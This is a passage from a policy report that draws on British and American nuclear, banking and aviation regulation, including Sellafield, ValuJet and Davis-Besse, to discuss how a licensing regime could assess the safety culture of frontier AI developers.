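A new company may also employ people who have safety records of their own. When one company takes over a nuclear site from another, ONR expects it to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, to retain their expertise and knowledge of the site. Many AI companies start with people who have left other AI companies, and a regulator could ask how those people behaved in their earlier jobs. This would be most useful for judging the founders and less useful for judging the new company's habits, since an engineer who spoke up freely under one manager may keep quiet under another.

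ONR makes some allowances for small applicants. Its *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* (March 2026) applies to organizations that would typically need fewer than 50 people in their nuclear baseline. These organizations have to identify the key posts when they apply but don't have to fill them all. ONR accepts that some roles will depend on a single expert, and that one person may hold two of these roles if they are competent and have time for both. It also accepts a smaller internal challenge function if it is independent.

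ONR allows shadow working to be limited to the riskiest early activities, with more of it later, because a long rehearsal is relatively expensive for a small organization and can take people away from where they are most needed. It also warns that losing a large part of the workforce quickly can damage safety culture.

These allowances depend on the hazard being low as well as on the company being small. The two tend to go together in the nuclear industry, because a reactor that poses little danger usually has a small staff. They may not go together in AI, where 40 people with enough money could rent the computers to train a very capable model. If a licensing body copied ONR's allowances but looked only at headcount, it would be most lenient with a company that had almost nobody to check its work.

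### A bank with £50,000

Britain's bank regulators let a new bank open in stages. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, can authorize a bank with restrictions while it finishes setting itself up, a stage called mobilization. According to the Bank of England, a bank in this stage may hold no more than £50,000 in deposits across all customers. The stage should last no more than 12 months. The bank has to apply to leave at least three months before the end, so it has about nine months to finish the work.

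The bank must satisfy the basic legal conditions for authorization, and its lower capital requirements, from the first day. Other things can be incomplete:

| | On entering mobilization | On leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and usually a finance chief; other critical roles identified | All key senior managers, normally with at least two independent directors |
| Risk management | Nearly final framework, with the necessary controls working | Complete |
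| Computer systems | Outline of how the bank will build and test them | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | A plan for writing them | Complete |

Mobilization also lets the regulators observe how the bank is run. They receive the board's papers every month and regular progress reports, and they treat a bank's ability to keep to its own plan as evidence of how well it is governed. If they become worried about its culture or governance during this time, the bank must fix the problem and add controls to keep it from recurring before they lift the restrictions. A bank that can't finish on time or to the required standard may lose its authorization.

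The PRA can be patient because a tiny bank can fail without much harm. It acknowledges that a new bank's risk management and governance are "untested" when the bank is authorized. An AI developer is harder to restrict in this way, because limiting its customers would do little about a model that was dangerous inside the company or that a thief could copy. The limit would have to apply to the models it trained, and the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Under such a limit, the company could build its security, hire testers and practice on weaker models. But the regulator would have to set the limit low enough that failure was tolerable and high enough that the practice resembled work on frontier models.

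Supervision continues after mobilization. The PRA regards two independent directors as good practice for a new bank, three including the chair after three years, and perhaps a majority of the board after five. It typically expects mature controls by year five. It has also noticed that banks tend to outgrow their controls and then need expensive repairs, so it wants boards to control the risks of rapid growth before the growth starts. A timetable in years can't ensure this by itself, because one bank may take five years to double in size and another may take one.

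A newly licensed company may already be large, as Revolut was. When it received its restricted license in July 2024, it already had more than nine million customers in Britain for its other financial services, which continued as before. It left mobilization in March 2026, more than 19 months later, with 13 million. Reuters (2026) reports that it had also waited three years for the restricted license. The extra months in mobilization could mean that the regulators held a large applicant to a high standard, or that a process for small start-ups didn't suit a company of that size.

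### ValuJet

ValuJet was a low-cost American airline that began flying in October 1993. Once certified, it added planes and routes very quickly. On May 11, 1996, its Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, adopted its *ValuJet592 Accident Report* in August 1997. According to the report, the fire began in the cargo hold when one or more chemical oxygen generators went off. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had handed them over for shipment without safety caps or proper packaging. The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech had mishandled the generators, ValuJet had not overseen its contractors properly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not required airlines to install smoke detectors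 and fire-extinguishing equipment in holds of that type. It listed the FAA's poor monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance as a contributing factor.

The FAA had noticed that ValuJet was in trouble. Its Atlanta office inspected the airline more closely than usual and found many problems. In mid-February 1996 an internal FAA report recommended that the agency consider making ValuJet go through certification again immediately. FAA headquarters did not specifically respond to those concerns, and the NTSB criticized it for this. The Atlanta office did stop the airline from growing further that month. The NTSB found that by then ValuJet had outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance, and that the FAA should have seen this sooner.

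The extra inspections before the crash did not cover the contractors who did ValuJet's heavy maintenance, either. ValuJet's principal maintenance inspector never completed an inspection at the Miami facility of SabreTech, one of those contractors. He went there once to join an inspection but left after about three hours to attend to other business. The inspector responsible for the facility had 30 other certificate holders to oversee. After the crash, the FAA inspected the facility properly and found deficiencies that led SabreTech to surrender its certificate.

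The FAA's staffing model made matters worse. While ValuJet was growing, the model showed the Atlanta office as overstaffed, so the regional office turned down the Atlanta manager's requests for more inspectors. The Atlanta office could watch ValuJet more closely only by watching other airlines less. After investigating a December 1995 accident at another airline, Tower Air, the NTSB recommended that the FAA set standards for closer surveillance based on rapid growth, change, complexity and accident history, and change its staffing to match. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes FAA administrator David Hinson, who told Congress in June 1996 that the airline's growth had caused problems that the agency should have "dealt with sooner and more aggressively".

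Growth alone does not explain the crash. The NTSB had recommended fire detection and suppression for cargo holds like Flight 592's in 1988, and it concluded that the plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them. Someone who thinks regulators should concentrate on the product could therefore cite ValuJet too. But the case also shows that an airline can hold a valid certificate after the organization that earned it has changed drastically, and that a regulator can see this happening and still act late.

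### When a company doubles in a year

*Illustration 3. How growth makes an assessment outdated.* An assessor examines a company's culture in January, when it has 1,000 employees. During the year, 150 of them leave and the company hires 1,150 people, all of whom stay, so it ends the year with 2,000 employees.

| | People | Share of staff in December |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the assessment | 850 | 42.5% |
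| In their first year | 1,150 | 57.5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 100% |

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff in January, and 80 percent of them say in a survey that they could delay a launch without hurting their careers. By the end of the year 150 of them have left, and hiring has doubled the company to 2,000. If the people who left were typical and nobody who stayed has changed their mind, 680 of the remaining 850 still think so. The share for the whole company is then 34 percent if none of the newcomers agree and 91.5 percent if all of them do. The regulator can't tell from the January survey which figure is closer to the truth. If the company doubles again the next year and loses staff at the same rate, only about 18 percent of its people will have been there for the January assessment.

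The culture hasn't necessarily got worse, and the newcomers may have come from more careful companies. Although outnumbered, the 850 experienced people hold most of the senior posts and can teach the 1,150 new ones a great deal. But they have less time to do it, because each now has more than one newcomer to teach on top of their own job. Growth also affects some teams more than others. If the company increased its testers from four to ten and two of the original four had left, eight of the ten would be new, and they would learn mainly from their managers what happens to people who delay a launch.

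A license could address this with a growth trigger, a rule that requires a new assessment once the company has changed by a set amount. For example, the regulator could reassess a developer once a third of its staff, or a third of any team with a safety role, had joined since the last assessment. If the company in the illustration hired and lost people at a steady rate, it would reach that point in just under five months, about seven months before an annual review.

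One third is arbitrary, and a quarter or a half would also be defensible. A fixed number allows a review to start without anyone having to accuse the company of anything. British nuclear regulation already has a fixed threshold for ownership. License holders must tell ONR about any change of 5 percent or more in who owns or controls them, within ten days of learning of it. Condition 36 would probably also cover a doubling of staff, since it applies to any change in resources that may affect safety, but most of ONR's examples concern cuts, mergers or outsourcing.

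ValuJet's history suggests that a company should have to report its hiring plans before it carries them out, because a halt comes too late once it has outgrown its controls. The staff count should include contractors, or a company could grow by outsourcing and never reach the threshold. The threshold should also reflect some measure of the work itself, since ValuJet added planes and routes as well as people, and an AI developer can multiply its computing power without hiring anyone. The regulator needs spare inspectors for the reviews, or it will have to take them off other companies' inspections.

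The review could be short. An assessor might survey the newcomers, interview some of them privately, and check whether the safety teams had grown as fast as the rest of the company. The license would continue during the review, though the regulator might withhold permission for the next major step. If every trigger automatically suspended the license, companies would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, perhaps by delaying hiring testers they needed.

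### Newcomers and incumbents

Staged entry can protect established companies. A newcomer has to pay for a rehearsal, and for the regulator's time, before it earns anything. It may also have to wait, since ONR has limited staff and can schedule applications around its other work. A year's delay matters little for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but in that time an AI newcomer's best model could become obsolete as its established competitors train better ones.

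British regulators introduced mobilization to help new banks compete. A bank may struggle to raise money before it is authorized, and without money it can't build the systems it needs for authorization. A restricted license helps it raise money before those systems are complete. Staged entry makes it easier to enter a market if the law would otherwise require a complete organization on the first day, but harder if the law would otherwise require no license. It would protect incumbents less if the regulator had firm deadlines for its own decisions and let companies work freely below the frontier while they waited.

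Excusing the incumbents is probably the greater danger. When a licensing law took effect, the established developers would point to their experience and ask for full licenses at once. ONR's practice of asking for little shadow working from existing license holders does not support them, because ONR relies on years of its own inspections and no regulator has inspected a frontier AI developer in that way. The established developers would all be new license holders. Unlike a start-up, they would have records for an assessor to examine, but nobody would yet have checked those records against the standards of a license.

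The incumbents also have the most capable models, and a company that doubles its staff may be as unfamiliar to its regulator as a new one. A regulator couldn't sensibly shut them all down while it assessed them, but it could give them temporary licenses that let existing services continue, with a fixed expiry date and a hold point before the next large training run. The expiry date would work only if the regulator was willing to let a license lapse, which would be much harder with a company that millions of people used every day than with a bank that held £50,000.

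## Sellafield: oversight of culture under a license in practice

Sellafield, on the coast of Cumbria in northwest England, is Britain's largest nuclear site. It began in the late 1940s as a plant to make plutonium for weapons, and later reprocessed used reactor fuel until 2022. Most of the work now is emptying old buildings and storing their contents more safely. The worst of them are ponds and silos from the 1950s and 1960s, whose designers gave little thought to getting the waste out again. The site also stores about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium. In October 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the cleanup would cost an estimated £136 billion and last until 2125.

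Sellafield Ltd, which holds the nuclear site licence, belongs to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body. It therefore has no private shareholders, but it does have budgets and deadlines. ONR publishes a report on the site every six months, along with summaries of its inspections, so outsiders can follow in some detail what happens after a regulator grants a license.

### The three attention levels

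ONR gives every licensed site a published attention level: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) explains that the level depends on the site's overall performance over the past 12 months, the operational problems it is dealing with, or both. Safety and security can have different levels, and so can different parts of a large site.

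ONR gives some parts of Sellafield a high level of attention largely because of what they contain. It would watch a leaking 1960s silo closely however well it was managed. But cybersecurity had a high level because the company was doing it badly. The published level doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a long period of close attention is weak evidence of bad management.

More attention means more inspections, more meetings with senior managers, and an improvement plan that ONR and the company agree on. ONR logs each significant shortfall as a "regulatory issue", graded from 1 (the most serious) to 4, and keeps it open until the company has dealt with it. Some concern how a company is led, such as the level 1 issue about leadership, governance and decision making at Devonport Royal Dockyard, which maintains nuclear submarines. ONR closed that issue in 2024/25 and returned the dockyard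 to routine attention the following year.

A higher level of attention is not a penalty and adds no legal duties, but ONR charges companies for its work, so closer attention presumably costs them more. Before it lowers a level, ONR wants evidence of "sustained improvement over a prolonged period" (ONR, 2025). To correct a shortfall, it usually starts with an enforcement letter setting out what the company should fix. In 2024/25 it sent 33 such letters across the industry and took formal enforcement action ten times, issuing nine improvement notices and one security direction.

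The main matters at Sellafield stood as follows in the latest published accounts, most of them in ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

| Matter | Attention level | Latest published position |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the old ponds and silos | Significantly enhanced in March 2024 and since | No change |
| Plutonium and other special nuclear materials | Significantly enhanced in March 2024 and since | No change |
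| Analytical Services, the site's laboratories | Raised to significantly enhanced in 2024/25 | Could return to routine in 2027 |
| Safety on the rest of the site | Enhanced in March 2024 and since | No change |
| Cybersecurity | Significantly enhanced from 2021/22, enhanced from November 2025 | Five more outcomes to achieve over two years |
| Physical security | Enhanced, then routine | Routine since November 2024, announced in February 2025 |

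Physical security is the clearest success on the list, but the public can learn little from it. ONR lowered its level of scrutiny after two years of inspections, according to Computer Weekly, and after the site had passed a demanding exercise. Dalton (2025) reports in *UK Regulator Ends Extra Security Checks At Sellafield* that ONR would not disclose what had prompted the extra scrutiny. Disclosure could show thieves where a plutonium store is weak, but without it nobody outside can tell whether the trouble lay in the fences, the guards or the managers.

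### Learning from near misses

ONR has Sellafield's "organisational learning" under enhanced attention, and in December 2025 two inspectors examined how the company learned from near misses that could easily have done great harm. Of the four they picked, the company had investigated two, only one of them with a method capable of finding a root cause. Neither investigation led to action on company-wide causes.

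In ONR's *Sellafield*, the lead inspector rated the company amber, meaning that ONR seeks improvement, on both license conditions examined. Under Condition 7, which covers incidents, the company had no established way to identify serious near misses in nuclear or radiological safety. Its guidance on sorting incident reports by seriousness was unworkable, and staff routinely departed from it. Under Condition 17, which covers management systems, the inspector found no evidence that the managers responsible for the learning process checked it themselves. A second layer of checks had not covered the sorting or the investigations. The company received a third amber rating under general health and safety regulations from 1999 because the same weaknesses affected ordinary workplace safety. Many staff also misunderstood what a root cause was, so they couldn't tell when an investigation had stopped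 too early.

This inspection shows how ONR addresses culture through conditions that don't mention it. The findings match two of ONR's warning flags, missed learning and drift from standards. The inspector could point to a missing procedure and to guidance that nobody followed, without having to argue that Sellafield's culture was poor. Four events are too few to estimate how often the company's investigations fail. But the finding under Condition 7 doesn't depend on the sample, because it concerns whether the company has a way of identifying these events.

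The inspector concluded that the weaknesses did not materially increase the risk to workers or the public at that time, and praised the skills of the team that sorts the reports. ONR followed up with an enforcement letter in January 2026. At a meeting that month, according to ONR (2026), officials discussed the company's use of incentives and its record on spotting hazards, and warned against arrangements that encouraged "superficial compliance". The warning is sensible, because a company that rewards staff for reporting hazards may collect hundreds of reports of minor problems, such as loose handrails, and learn nothing about how it nearly had a serious accident.

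Sellafield's maintenance record suggests why this kind of learning matters. Between January 2023 and January 2026, four inspections in the buildings that hold special nuclear materials resulted in amber ratings under Condition 28, which covers maintenance and testing. The faults were in different systems, but ONR took them together as evidence that the company was carrying out its own arrangements poorly. After an amber rating, the company had evidently fixed the inspected system more reliably than it had corrected the habit behind the fault. In February 2026 ONR sent another enforcement letter, this time about the trend as well as the latest case.

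### Enough people, now and later

From April 2025 to March 2026, inspectors examined "people and process" at two of the old silos to find out whether the company could carry out its plans for emptying them. ONR published two records of this work. Their wording is almost the same, but their ratings for Condition 36, on organizational capability, differ because each record covers a different building.

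At the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, inspectors found mature planning for staff and training, supported by good evidence, and ONR's *Sellafield Site* rates the license condition green. Planning at the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo was less developed and seemed reactive. It was unclear how the unit would operate in future, and the company's plans for people and skills were not yet good enough to support waste retrieval. The companion record, also titled *Sellafield Site*, therefore rates the condition amber there.

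Both silos got green ratings for training, qualified staff and operating instructions. At the second silo, the inspectors' concern was that the company couldn't show it would have enough of the right people later. ONR could draw this distinction only because it inspected the two buildings separately. A single rating for the company would have hidden it, and culture can vary between buildings at least as much as planning does. Sellafield is now merging the two silos into one operating unit, which ONR thinks has already helped.

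The company as a whole has a similar problem. ONR has an open regulatory issue because Sellafield has not adequately demonstrated that it has enough people to maintain nuclear safety. The company is working on its nuclear baseline and on its oversight of people in critical jobs, and ONR has agreed to new dates for parts of the plan. Sellafield is also reorganizing and running a voluntary exit scheme for staff. Until it finishes working out which people it needs, it will have trouble proving that it can spare those who leave, even if most of them hold jobs with little bearing on safety. ONR held a workshop with the company in March 2026 about the cumulative effect of these changes. ONR's site report for the period records no order to halt any of them.

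A run of small failures can be hard to interpret, as emergency staffing at Sellafield shows. The site must always have certain people on hand in case of an accident, and the company has reported many occasions when somebody was missing. In its 2025 annual report on the industry, ONR treated these shortfalls as minor, noting that the company sometimes counted a single absence as a fundamental gap even when others could do the job. Sellafield's reports of missing staff largely accounted for a 36 percent rise in nuclear safety incident reports across Britain in 2024/25.

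That same October, ONR sent Sellafield an enforcement letter about the combined effect of the shortfalls on its emergency plan. The two judgments are compatible, because many individually harmless absences can still mean that a company has come to accept being short of staff. Sellafield replied in March 2026 that it was confident it could carry out the plan. It accepted that it had to avoid treating shortfalls as normal, and it set up a steering group of senior staff. ONR knew about the pattern because Sellafield had reported it. The company might have reported fewer absences if it had expected to be punished for each one.

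Some of the evidence on staff is good. In February 2026, inspectors checked how Sellafield trained and qualified supervisors it had recruited from outside the nuclear industry over the previous two years for posts that require formal authorization. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) records that they gave green ratings under both relevant license conditions.

Little information about Sellafield's culture itself is public. In March 2026 ONR met Sellafield's chief people officer to discuss leadership, whether staff feel safe to speak up, and the results of the company's first survey using the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory questionnaire. ONR found the discussion valuable, but its site report does not include the survey results.

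In June 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, reported that Sellafield had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from the old buildings. It also reported signs of a poor workplace culture at parts of the site. The company had signed 16 non-disclosure agreements in three years, and the committee asked the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to publish information about bullying. Non-disclosure agreements have ordinary uses and don't prove that managers bullied anyone, but they make bullying harder to uncover. An employee who has seen a colleague leave under one may also hesitate to challenge a decision.

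### The cybersecurity prosecution

The most severe action against Sellafield in recent years was a prosecution under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, not under the license conditions. In 2024 the company pleaded guilty to offenses committed over four years from 2019. It had not protected sensitive nuclear information or arranged yearly tests of its computer systems as its approved security plan required. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The court fined the company about £332,000.

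These charges suited a court because it could readily establish whether Sellafield had arranged its annual test. Proving that the company's management system failed to give safety due priority would have been much harder. Yet ONR described the cause as a failure of management. In teiss' *Sellafield nuclear facility fined £332,000 over significant data security failings*, an ONR official says that the failings "were known about for a considerable length of time" and that Sellafield did not respond effectively despite ONR's interventions. The official attributes the later improvement to new leaders and more resources.

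The fine can't have had much effect on Sellafield's finances. The company spends more than £2 billion a year, so £332,000 is less than two hours' spending, and because it is publicly owned, taxpayers paid the fine. The prosecution probably mattered more for the publicity and its effect on the people in charge.

### Who found the problems, and who fixed them

The regulator, ONR, had placed Sellafield under significantly enhanced attention for cybersecurity in 2021/22, well before *The Guardian* published a series of articles about hacking and workplace culture at the site in December 2023. But most of the public first heard about the cybersecurity problems from those articles. Journalists and members of Parliament have also told the public more about bullying at Sellafield than ONR has. An inspection revealed the weaknesses in learning from near misses, and the company's own reports revealed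 the staffing shortfalls.

Correction has been slow. It took about four years for ONR to lower its level of attention to cybersecurity by one step, and the company has two more years to achieve the outcomes needed for routine attention. The offenses continued for a time after ONR began its closest scrutiny. In November 2025 ONR said that better governance had become established over "the past two years", which dates the improvement from about the end of 2023, well over a year after ONR began giving the matter its highest level of attention.

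A case involving a crane moved at a similar pace. On April 17, 2025, steel ropes fell from an overhead crane while contractors were replacing them. Workers were nearby, but nobody was hurt. ONR received the official notification eight days later and decided in May to investigate. In June 2026, it served an improvement notice because it judged that Sellafield had not supervised the work properly. ONR gave the company until November 13 to comply, nearly 19 months after the ropes fell (ONR, 2026). Investigators need time to establish the facts, but contractors were presumably doing other jobs under the same kind of supervision in the meantime.

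Analytical Services has progressed faster. Since ONR raised the laboratories' attention level in 2024/25, they have repaired their roof and ventilation and replaced the main electrical distribution board, and ONR thinks they could return to routine attention in 2027. Physical repairs are easier to make than changes to a habit of shallow investigation, and it is much easier to tell when they are complete.

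It is difficult to say how much of the improvement is due to ONR. ONR attributes the progress in cybersecurity to its own increased focus, together with extra resources and proper attention from senior leaders. On physical security, ADS Group's *Sellafield security improvements recognised by ONR* quotes Sellafield's head of security, who called the result "a big team effort from across the company", and reports that ONR's director of regulation mentioned ONR's close work with Sellafield. These accounts are compatible, but they come from people with an interest in the answer.

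The timing also doesn't settle whether ONR caused the improvement. Around the end of 2023 Sellafield had bad press, a looming prosecution and new leadership, and any of these might have prompted progress on a neglected program. ONR also tends to raise a site's attention level when things are going unusually badly, and some of those sites would improve without help. And since ONR decides when a site has improved enough to move down a level, it is partly judging the results of its own intervention. The strongest evidence for ONR's influence is that Sellafield had to achieve seven defined outcomes in cybersecurity before ONR would lower the level, and the company is unlikely to have worked through that particular list unprompted. ONR probably made the improvement more thorough, but may have had less to do with when it started.

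Ordinary accidents and near misses still happen at Sellafield. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) recounts several from ONR's site report for April to September 2026, including heavy lead blocks that fell about six meters, a damaged container of special nuclear material, and an emergency evacuation after workers' air supply and its backup both failed. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that in October the chief nuclear inspector named industrial safety at Sellafield among the industry's weak points, though he judged that the sector was operating safely overall. A site with more than 10,000 workers will always have incidents, so this list can't show whether Sellafield is getting better or worse.

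### A license that nobody can afford to withdraw

ONR could in principle revoke Sellafield's license, but someone would still have to cool and guard the waste and keep emptying the silos. Only people at Sellafield Ltd and its contractors know how to do this. Under the Nuclear Installations Act, a company that loses its license generally stays responsible for the site until the danger has ended or another company has a license for it.

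Smaller sanctions have the same problem. ONR can order the company to stop an operation, but the most dangerous operations at Sellafield are often the ones that make the site safer. If ONR halted work at a silo because of poor planning, the waste would stay longer in a building that is too old to hold it. Hold points have this drawback too. Sellafield needs ONR's agreement before it can start removing some high-risk packages of nuclear material from an old store. Delays in testing the equipment and meeting security requirements pushed the start beyond March 2026. ONR was right to insist on both, but each month of delay prolonged the risk of leaving the packages where they were. Managers know that an inspector in this position has good reason to compromise.

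A government can change who runs an indispensable site without changing the license. From 2008 a private consortium, Nuclear Management Partners, ran Sellafield Ltd under contract. After delays and rising costs, the government ended the arrangement, and in 2016 Sellafield Ltd became a subsidiary of the NDA. It held the license throughout. For a site like this, replacing the leadership is a more credible threat than closure, but the decision to do so was the owner's, and ONR has no general power to make it.

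Hartlepool, a nuclear power station that the energy company EDF runs in northeast England, is a useful comparison with Sellafield because it can be switched off. ONR had raised it to enhanced attention by March 2025 over workplace safety, the number of incidents and the production of its safety cases. EDF agreed to an improvement plan, but incidents kept increasing. ONR served an improvement notice, reported in August 2025, after a release from a steam valve damaged a worker's hearing, according to Pashby (2026), in *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*. On March 24, 2026, ONR moved the station to significantly enhanced attention.

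EDF reported 36 incidents at Hartlepool between January 2025 and May 2026, and 35 were rated "without safety significance", but ONR says that some of the events there harmed workers and that others could have. The incidents mostly concerned ordinary workplace safety, which a rating designed for nuclear events would largely not cover.

A shutdown at Hartlepool would cost EDF money and make the reactors less dangerous, although the country would lose the electricity and the used fuel would still need care. The threat of a shutdown is therefore much more credible than at Sellafield. ONR has not carried it out because it still judges the station safe to operate. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Enhanced oversight for Hartlepool*, ONR said the new level of attention reflected the extra effort it needed to be confident that the station was safe. In October 2026 the station was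 still under significantly enhanced attention.

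## How American nuclear regulation handles character and safety culture

No British license condition mentions culture, but American law mentions something close to it, an applicant's "character". Under Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*License applications* in the U.S. Code), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can ask for whatever it needs to judge an applicant's character, citizenship, and technical and financial qualifications. The Act doesn't define character or oblige the NRC to refuse an applicant who lacks it. Applicants are usually companies, so the commissioners have had to work out what a company's character is. In a 1980 case about two reactors under construction in Texas, they said a company could lose its license for abdicating responsibility for its project or failing to stay informed about it.

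### Three Mile Island Unit 1

The best-known test of competence and integrity followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the core of Unit 2 partly melted in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut down for refueling. The NRC ordered its operator, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until a licensing board had held hearings.

The commissioners asked the board whether the command structure suited safe operation, whether the plant had enough qualified operators and technical staff, and whether financial concerns improperly influenced technical decisions. The board could answer most of these questions from organization charts, staff records and testimony, and in August 1981 it answered them largely in the company's favor.

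Questions of integrity took much longer to resolve. The board reopened its hearing because operators had cheated on the NRC's licensing examinations. Investigators also found that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over those tests and no contest to six others.

In May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart, and Unit 1 ran again that October. They tied character to conduct that bears on safety, namely whether a company is candid and truthful, is willing to follow the rules, and accepts responsibility for protecting the public. They would not count misconduct with no reasonable connection to these.

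By then GPU Nuclear, a new company under the same parent, ran the plant, and several of the managers in charge before the accident no longer helped run it. The owners had lost more than six years of electricity from an undamaged plant and had reorganized its management before it restarted. This is some evidence that the character criterion has force, although the corporate group kept its reactor despite a criminal conviction over safety tests. The case suggests that a regulator can use a character test to change who runs a company more easily than to shut the company out. The hearings were also slow, because each new allegation could reopen questions the board thought it had settled.

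### A policy statement instead of a rule

The NRC's main text on safety culture does not bind license holders at all. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviors that result when leaders and staff commit themselves to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits:

| Trait | What the NRC expects |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do |
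| Problem identification and resolution | People find, evaluate and correct problems promptly |
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety |
| Work processes | Staff plan and control work so that it stays safe |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to learn about safety and use them |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation |
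| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organization |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions |

The commissioners asked for a broader policy in 2008, after several failures of security culture. In the most visible case, guards at a nuclear plant slept in a "ready room" during their shift. Industry representatives, state officials and members of the public agreed on the definition and eight of the traits at a workshop in February 2010. The NRC added the ninth, a questioning attitude, because its staff worried about complacency and because an industry study found strong support for the trait among plant workers.

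Some commenters asked how the NRC would enforce its safety culture policy statement, and it answered that a policy statement can't be enforced. The commissioners kept the option of writing a rule but believed that, for the time being, a statement would engage the people concerned more effectively. The statement applies to hospitals, industrial radiographers and parts suppliers as well as power plants, and the NRC expected some of them to find it harder to put into practice than others. A rule detailed enough to enforce at a reactor might have made little sense in a clinic, but that is a weaker reason for not writing a rule for reactors alone.

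The NRC also promised to look at performance rather than monitor or trend an organization's values, which it left to the organization. It noted that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) scornfully pointed out that the NRC had called positive safety cultures important without taking any steps to require them. That describes the statement fairly, but the NRC has other ways to address safety culture.

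### Culture as the cause of a finding

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000, inspectors grade each thing they find the company did wrong by its importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Worse grades bring more inspections. Inspectors also look for the cause, and may link it to one of three "cross-cutting areas" that affect every part of a plant: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and a safety-conscious work environment. The NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* divides these areas into specific aspects.

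Suppose a pump fails because mechanics skipped a step in their instructions. The NRC can cite the company for the faulty maintenance and record human performance as the cause, though it can't cite the company for a culture of haste. If the same cause recurs in findings about different equipment, the NRC can identify a theme and check what the company does about it. Where performance is much worse, the NRC has a procedure for independently assessing the plant's safety culture.

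Inspectors can also ask workers whether they are afraid to raise safety concerns. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since September, suggests asking how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule. Its warning signs include several people in one work group who are unwilling to raise concerns with certain managers, and a sudden rise in complaints to the NRC to at least double the industry average. The NRC can enforce the law against retaliating against someone who raises a safety concern, but it has no rule against a workplace where everyone expects retaliation and none has occurred.

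The weakness of relying on findings is that inspectors can't act until they find a fault. The NRC added much of this process in the mid-2000s, after a fault at a plant in Ohio had grown large before anyone noticed it.

### Davis-Besse

The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) shut down its Davis-Besse reactor on February 16, 2002, to refuel it and inspect the nozzles through which the control rods enter. Other plants had found cracks in their nozzles. The NRC had considered requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for this inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run into February.

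On March 6 employees found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks in a nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure at that spot. The NRC later rated the company's failure red.

In its own analysis, summarized in the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004), FENOC blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum to meet regulatory requirements. It admitted to "a lack of sensitivity to nuclear safety" and a habit of justifying the plant's existing condition. Staff had treated symptoms instead of causes and had graded problems as less serious than they were. They had also left boric acid on the lid without finding out where it came from, although the company's program, which was adequate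 on paper, required them to remove it and inspect the metal underneath.

At first the NRC thought this analysis too narrow, because it covered too little of engineering and corporate support. In July 2003, after FENOC had done more work, the NRC accepted its account of the management failures. FENOC had already agreed, a week after the discovery, not to restart the reactor without the NRC's approval, which gave the NRC strong leverage over the company. A special oversight panel drew up a restart checklist that covered the organization's effectiveness as well as its equipment.

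In November 2003 FENOC told the NRC that the plant, its programs and its people were ready, apart from a few well-defined jobs. Inspectors who checked in December found problems the company had missed, and some equipment also failed. The NRC postponed the restart meeting, and the company's assessment of its own readiness became part of the evidence against it.

The evidence on safety culture was mixed too. In a February inspection report, the NRC (2004) concluded that the company's corrective actions had improved the safety culture overall. But in a November 2003 survey, staff in several important departments had answered some questions more negatively than in March. The inspectors left an item on the restart checklist open until they understood why.

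### The terms of the 2004 order

Grobe, in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, wrote for the oversight panel, which advised the NRC to allow the restart and, separately, to issue an order. The NRC did both on March 8, 2004. The order changed the plant's license with immediate effect and required the following:

- **Outside assessments.** FENOC had to hire independent organizations to assess four subjects: operations, the corrective action program, engineering, and safety culture, including whether staff felt free to raise concerns.
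- **Notice.** It had to tell the NRC who the assessors were, what qualifications they had and what they planned to examine, 90 days before each assessment.
- **Timing.** The first round was due by the end of 2004, and the assessments would be annual for five years.
- **Results.** It had to send the NRC all the results within 45 days, with any action plans needed to deal with them.
- **The reactor itself.** During a shutdown midway through the next operating cycle, it had to inspect the vessel for leaks, telephone the NRC within 24 hours if it found any, and report the results before restarting.

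These terms are much easier to enforce than "a positive safety culture" because the NRC could check whether FENOC had sent the report within 45 days. But the order only required the company to have its culture assessed. It didn't require the culture to be good, and it set no score below which the plant would have to shut. If the assessors had found frightened engineers, FENOC would have had to submit a plan, and the NRC would have had to take further action to impose anything stronger.

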